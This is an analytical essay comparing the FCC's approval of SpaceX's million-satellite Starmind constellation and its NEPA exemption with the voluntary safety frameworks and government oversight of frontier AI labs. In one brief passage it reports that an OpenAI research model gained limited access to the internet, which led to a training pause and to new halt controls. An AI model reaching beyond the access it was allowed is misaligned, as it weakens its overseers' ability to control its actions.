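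FCC staff approved the constellation, called Starmind, under delegated authority on November 25, ten months after SpaceX applied. The satellites will fly between 500 and 1,002 km up and communicate mainly by laser. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX may use its radio frequencies only for backup and emergency control. It must stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference. The FCC put off deciding whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites in ways other than burning them up in the atmosphere.

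*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must have one satellite in place by November 25, 2033, 10 percent of the constellation by the same date in 2035, 50 percent by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If SpaceX used the full time allowed, it would launch the last 500,000 satellites in two years. Before counting replacements, that is 250,000 a year, about 56 times the number that all operators launched in 2025. The first 100,000, due by 2035, would alone use up Hainaut's recommended total. SpaceX may never build at this rate, and the licence does not oblige it to, but the FCC's permission will not be what limits the constellation.

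The FCC said that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society called itself "disheartened and dismayed", and said in its statement on the approval that the FCC should consider optical astronomy because no other licensing agency can. In an earlier filing, the society had argued that the satellites would significantly harm federally funded observatories and that SpaceX's reply had not resolved the problem.

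The society is right about the gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and controlled re-entries that a spacecraft survives, but not those in which a satellite burns up. It is less clear that the FCC lacks the power to fill the gap. The agency has regulated debris for two decades under a statute written for radio, and it made SpaceX coordinate with the NSF. The FCC's *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), a September draft order, acknowledges in a footnote that the agency has examined the effects of satellites case by case and required applicants to address them.

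A brightness limit might still fail in court. Since 2024, American judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and Starmind's limited use of radio weakens the FCC's claim to regulate everything else about it. But the FCC did not test the limits of its power. It took the narrow view of its authority over harm while approving all one million satellites.

### Taking satellites out of environmental review

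The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" before they act, but it does not forbid them to approve harmful projects. For decades the FCC excluded nearly all its licences from detailed study, reasoning that communications equipment rarely does significant harm. Anyone could still petition for an environmental assessment, a short study that determines whether a full one is needed.

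The International Dark-Sky Association, which campaigns against light pollution, used this route against Starlink's second generation. It sued after the FCC licensed the first 7,500 satellites in December 2022 without an assessment. In July 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the licence. The court accepted the FCC's conclusion that the association had not shown effects serious enough to require an assessment, and did not have to decide whether NEPA applies in orbit.

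The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had meanwhile recommended that the FCC review whether large constellations belonged in the exclusion. The FCC agreed in 2022, but the recommendation was still open in June 2026. On September 30 the commissioners voted to exempt space activities from NEPA altogether (Jewett 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*), which made the review unnecessary.

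The draft order argues mainly that the government lacks the substantial control over satellite projects that would make them major federal actions. The FCC reasons that it assigns frequencies and some technical parameters, while the operator designs, flies and disposes of the satellites. Supporters add that NEPA was never meant for space. TechFreedom's *FCC should declare NEPA doesn't apply to outer space activities* points out that Congress passed the law just after the Apollo 11 landing without mentioning space, and in 2023 excluded "extraterritorial" activities from it. ITIF (2026) says that opponents have used NEPA lawsuits to delay projects until their backers gave up. The US Chamber of Commerce also supports the exemption, and Neal (2026), in *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order*, stresses that the debris rules remain in force.

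Seventeen state attorneys general and the District of Columbia opposed the exemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Satellite Operators Urge FCC to Exempt Them From NEPA Review* reports a warning during the debate that debris from uncontrolled re-entries could land on American soil. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) argued that the FCC had to assess a million satellites, each falling back after about five years, before licensing them. At that rate, a full constellation would drop about 200,000 satellites into the atmosphere every year. PEER also says far fewer could warm the air over the poles and disturb the magnetic fields that birds navigate by. Atmospheric models give some support to the warming claim, but the claim about birds is much more speculative.

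The argument from territory is weak where the effects reach the ground. The 2023 amendment excludes only decisions whose effects fall entirely outside American jurisdiction, but satellites brighten the sky over the United States and burn up in the atmosphere there. The argument from control is stronger, but it is in tension with the FCC's own licences, which specify Starlink's altitudes and can halt its launches if too many satellites fail. The draft would leave a million satellites outside environmental review, yet a radio tower over 200 feet tall would generally stay within it because the FCC must register the tower. The savings the FCC cites, more than $2 billion over ten years, come from a study of mobile phone companies, so they are little guide to what reviewing satellites would cost.

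Anyone who wanted to repeat the Dark-Sky case would now have to overturn the exemption before a court looked at the evidence of harm. That will be difficult, because the 2023 amendment lets the agency taking an action determine whether it has substantial control over that action.

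## How frontier AI labs compare

Researchers looking to history for lessons about governing AI have written mostly about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 such works and defends the practice, arguing that a precedent can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially. Comparisons with space are rarer and tend to concern treaties more than companies.

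In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) took the Outer Space Treaty as evidence that rival powers can agree on rules for a new technology at a tense time. She also noted that its drafters did not foresee cheap launches or companies like SpaceX. That oversight matters a good deal for AI, because private companies build the most capable models.

An undated grant application on Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects, goes much further and calls commercial space law "structurally isomorphic" to frontier AI. The applicant, a lawyer, argues that in both fields private firms impose risks on people worldwide who have no say, and that no state clearly has jurisdiction. The jurisdiction point does not fit Starlink, since the United States is responsible for it under Article VI and the FCC licenses it. It fits the labs even less, because their staff and most of their computers are on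 some country's territory. The applicant's interest in insurance is better founded, because American law requires launch companies to insure against damage to third parties, while AI labs have no such duty.

*Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) explains how a space company can gain government-like authority without displacing any government. Reusable rockets, experience and in-house production lower the company's costs as it grows, and others end up working within arrangements it has made. The closest thing to a direct comparison between Starlink and AI companies is HotAir's *Who Controls the Kill Switch?* (2026), an essay about suppliers that keep control of a product after selling it. Nobody appears to have published a full comparison, so the claim that labs set working rules as SpaceX did has no standard version and has to be tested point by point.

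### The rules labs write for themselves

The main ones are safety frameworks, in which a company describes the dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In broad terms, all three have the lab set a threshold, such as a model that could substantially help someone with basic training to make a biological weapon, and test new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab is supposed to add safeguards before going ahead. Anthropic tightened its security and filters for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

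AI labs can change the safety frameworks they write. Anthropic originally committed to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world might be less safe if one lab stopped while less careful rivals continued. Since April 2025 OpenAI's framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. By contrast, SpaceX has to ask the FCC to remove a licence condition, and objectors can respond.

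OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires one review before staff may use a model and another before release.

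On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate fits Anthropic's argument in February that a lab achieves little by pausing alone, but it is also a reason to doubt how much these voluntary measures restrain anyone.

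### What governments have done

The United States had no law for licensing AI models when Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks, and in June 2026 President Trump indicated that he did not want one. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, highlights a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

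On June 12 the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it had to withdraw the models everywhere. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, says the government had never before enforced export controls against a live AI model. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

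The decision's legal basis was weak. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department could have tried to list the models themselves as controlled goods, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary". Officials had apparently reacted to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and had no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous.

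Two weeks later, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has not published it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers or who may read it. The government could clearly stop a model when it wanted to, but no statute set out when it would do so.

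The administration turned to pledges on September 29, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The government chose not to regulate these companies, much as the FCC chose to approve Starlink.

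The accord had no deadlines until December 3. The companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The White House says the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). OpenAI's September pause followed an incident of roughly this kind. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

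The European Union does have a statute, the AI Act, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Duties that were to begin in August 2026 will now begin on December 2, 2027, and those that were to begin in August 2027 will now begin on August 2, 2028. Slowness caused the delay, since the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The delay has little bearing on frontier labs because the Act covers general-purpose models in separate provisions that began to apply in August 2025.

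### Where the cases are alike

In both industries, companies adopted safety practices before the law required them. SpaceX dimmed its satellites and chose its own threshold for avoiding collisions, and AI labs wrote safety frameworks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, now requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. The developers still write most of the content, much as the FCC required SpaceX to reach an agreement with the National Science Foundation but let the two of them settle the terms.

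But the labs' practices are less clearly de facto rules. Other satellite operators have to plan around Starlink to avoid collisions, whereas nothing forces a rival lab to plan around Anthropic's framework, and a lab that ignores it may even save time. The best counterargument is that public pressure pushes labs to follow one another, as the risk of collision pushes satellite operators to plan around Starlink. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California then required the largest to do so. This argument is fair for the publication of frameworks but weaker for their contents, since neither the promise nor the Californian law stopped Anthropic from removing its most demanding commitment.

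Companies in both fields also propose the rules they want. SpaceX petitioned the FCC to replace the EPFD limits, and the FCC largely did so. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would require no licence for evaluators of AI models, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the passage on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

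SpaceX's petition led to a public proceeding in which DirecTV and SES could object and the FCC had to answer them in writing, whereas Anthropic's critics saw its draft because someone leaked it. SpaceX also got the rule it asked for, while Anthropic has not got the law it wants. Companies in every regulated industry lobby for rules that suit them, so the fact that both companies did so means little by itself. The FCC's reliance on SpaceX's measurements was more unusual. The White House accord leaves even more to the AI companies, which set their own internal standards and hire their own auditors.

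American officials and analysts also use competition, especially with China, as a reason to move fast in both fields. The FCC listed "dominance in space" among the benefits of licensing more Starlink satellites. Stratfor warned that limits on releasing models could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The argument has a better legal basis in orbit, where an earlier ITU filing gives one constellation priority over a later one. No treaty gives a lab similar rights for being the first to train a model. But Starlink is so far ahead of the Chinese constellations that a few months' delay would hardly threaten its lead, whereas AI labs have closer competitors and could lose more ground. The administration still took two American models off the market in June, which suggests that officials do not always put competition with China first.

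### When a supplier's terms bind a government

In September 2022 Ukraine sent naval drones that relied on Starlink to attack the Russian fleet off Crimea, but the drones had no connection there. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off, then corrected himself, saying that Starlink had not been active near Crimea and that Musk had refused a request to extend it. HotAir's essay gives the corrected version. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had separately ordered a shutdown over parts of southern and eastern Ukraine later in September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The refusal over Crimea alone shows that one executive could limit what a government at war was able to do.

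HotAir's essay attributes this to how the product is sold. A government that buys a tank owns it, and the manufacturer cannot disable it during a battle. With satellite internet or an AI model, the government depends on a supplier that still controls updates, access and permitted uses.

Anthropic tried to enforce such limits on the Pentagon. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that the company was particularly concerned about the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials replied that the military could not argue with a supplier over individual uses. According to Lawfare, an online legal journal, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security on February 27, 2026, and President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its technology. OpenAI reached its own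 deal with the Pentagon at the same time. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes the affair as a sign of how far the administration will go to make large technology companies comply.

The Pentagon later signed agreements with seven of Anthropic's competitors that allow "lawful operational use" of their models. The Next Web concludes that if a company sets specific limits, the military will replace it with one that does not. So Anthropic's terms constrained the United States only until it found other suppliers. Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink in 2022, and Musk's refusal held.

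Governments without their own labs are in a position closer to Ukraine's, except that both Washington and the company can cut them off. The June order took Anthropic's models away from users in every country. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* describes a similar case, in which commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the Iran conflict under pressure from the American government.

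### Where they differ

A satellite operator needs a licence before it launches, but American law requires no licence to train or release an AI model. Two developments have narrowed this difference. FCC licences for low-orbit operators have become longer, faster to obtain and easier to transfer (Phenomenal World, 2026), and the unpublished AI framework may work like a licence in practice. But Starlink's licence is a public document with deadlines and reporting duties, so Viasat could petition against it and the International Dark-Sky Association could challenge it in court. Critics of an AI lab can't read the framework's conditions, so they can't contest them. The lack of a licence has not always meant gentler treatment. Anthropic lost two products for nearly three weeks, whereas the FCC has never switched off Starlink.

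Outsiders can also count satellites, because trackers publish their orbits and radio telescopes can detect them. Nobody outside a lab can count the models its staff use internally, and the public depends largely on OpenAI for the account of its September incident. Data centres are visible from orbit and draw enormous amounts of power, which gives outsiders a rough idea of how much computing a lab has, but hardly any of what its models can do. Satellite trackers face a milder version of this problem because they cannot see where an operator will move a satellite next, and the FCC's data-sharing rule helps to fill that gap. The accord's auditors could do something similar for AI if they see internal models and report to someone outside the company.

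Starlink also differs from AI labs in needing radio frequencies, which are scarce. Governments were therefore licensing their use long before satellites existed, and the FCC already had a statute to apply to Starlink. Training a model does not prevent another lab from training one. AI companies do compete for scarce chips and electricity, but they buy these on markets and need no regulator to prevent interference between their models. A license benefits SpaceX by protecting its signals. A lab has less to gain from one, which may help explain why Commerce had to use export law when it wanted to act.

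In both industries, some mistakes can be undone and others can't. A dead satellite at 480 km falls within months, but some satellites in SpaceX's planned Starmind constellation will fly as high as 1,002 km, where a dead one can stay up for centuries. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most capable models on servers they control. Anthropic withdrew two of them on a single order from the Commerce Department, which no operator could do with thousands of satellites. But Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy them, and export controls help only at certain chokepoints. Publishing a model's weights, or letting them be stolen, is much harder to undo than leaving a dead satellite at 480 km.

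The worst harms people fear from frontier AI are much larger than those they fear from satellites. Debris could make a useful band of orbits too dangerous for satellites, while labs' own frameworks deal with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people and, in some cases, with models that escape human control. Satellites have already collided, whereas AI catastrophes on this scale remain forecasts, which is a reason to treat the probabilities differently. But a small chance of mass death can still outweigh a much likelier loss of satellites. The difference in severity also makes it harder to defend relying on a company's own tests, because a wrong result in a lab's test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could lead to deaths, while an error in SpaceX's measurements would mean that some people lose satellite television for a few hours a year.

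### SpaceX on both sides

SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI lab, xAI, in February 2026, and in June it listed its shares at a valuation of just under $1.8 trillion, according to Brookings. It therefore operates Starlink and is also one of the six companies that signed the accord. Its FCC satellite licences set launch deadlines and a limit on failures. The accord asks for safety teams and auditors for its AI models, but it is voluntary and SpaceX can withdraw. Since the same company runs both businesses, the contrast comes from the law that each business faces, not from satellite operators being more responsible than AI labs.

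Starmind would combine the two businesses by running AI computing in orbit. The FCC has no authority over the models that would run on the satellites. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) warns that no regulator can board an orbiting server to inspect it, and that states could not easily shut such a system down. The warning about inspection is sound, but the one about shutdown is less convincing for the United States. In June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic an order, and Anthropic complied without the department having to touch a server. The department could give SpaceX the same kind of order about a computer in orbit, while most other governments would have to ask Washington to do it for them.
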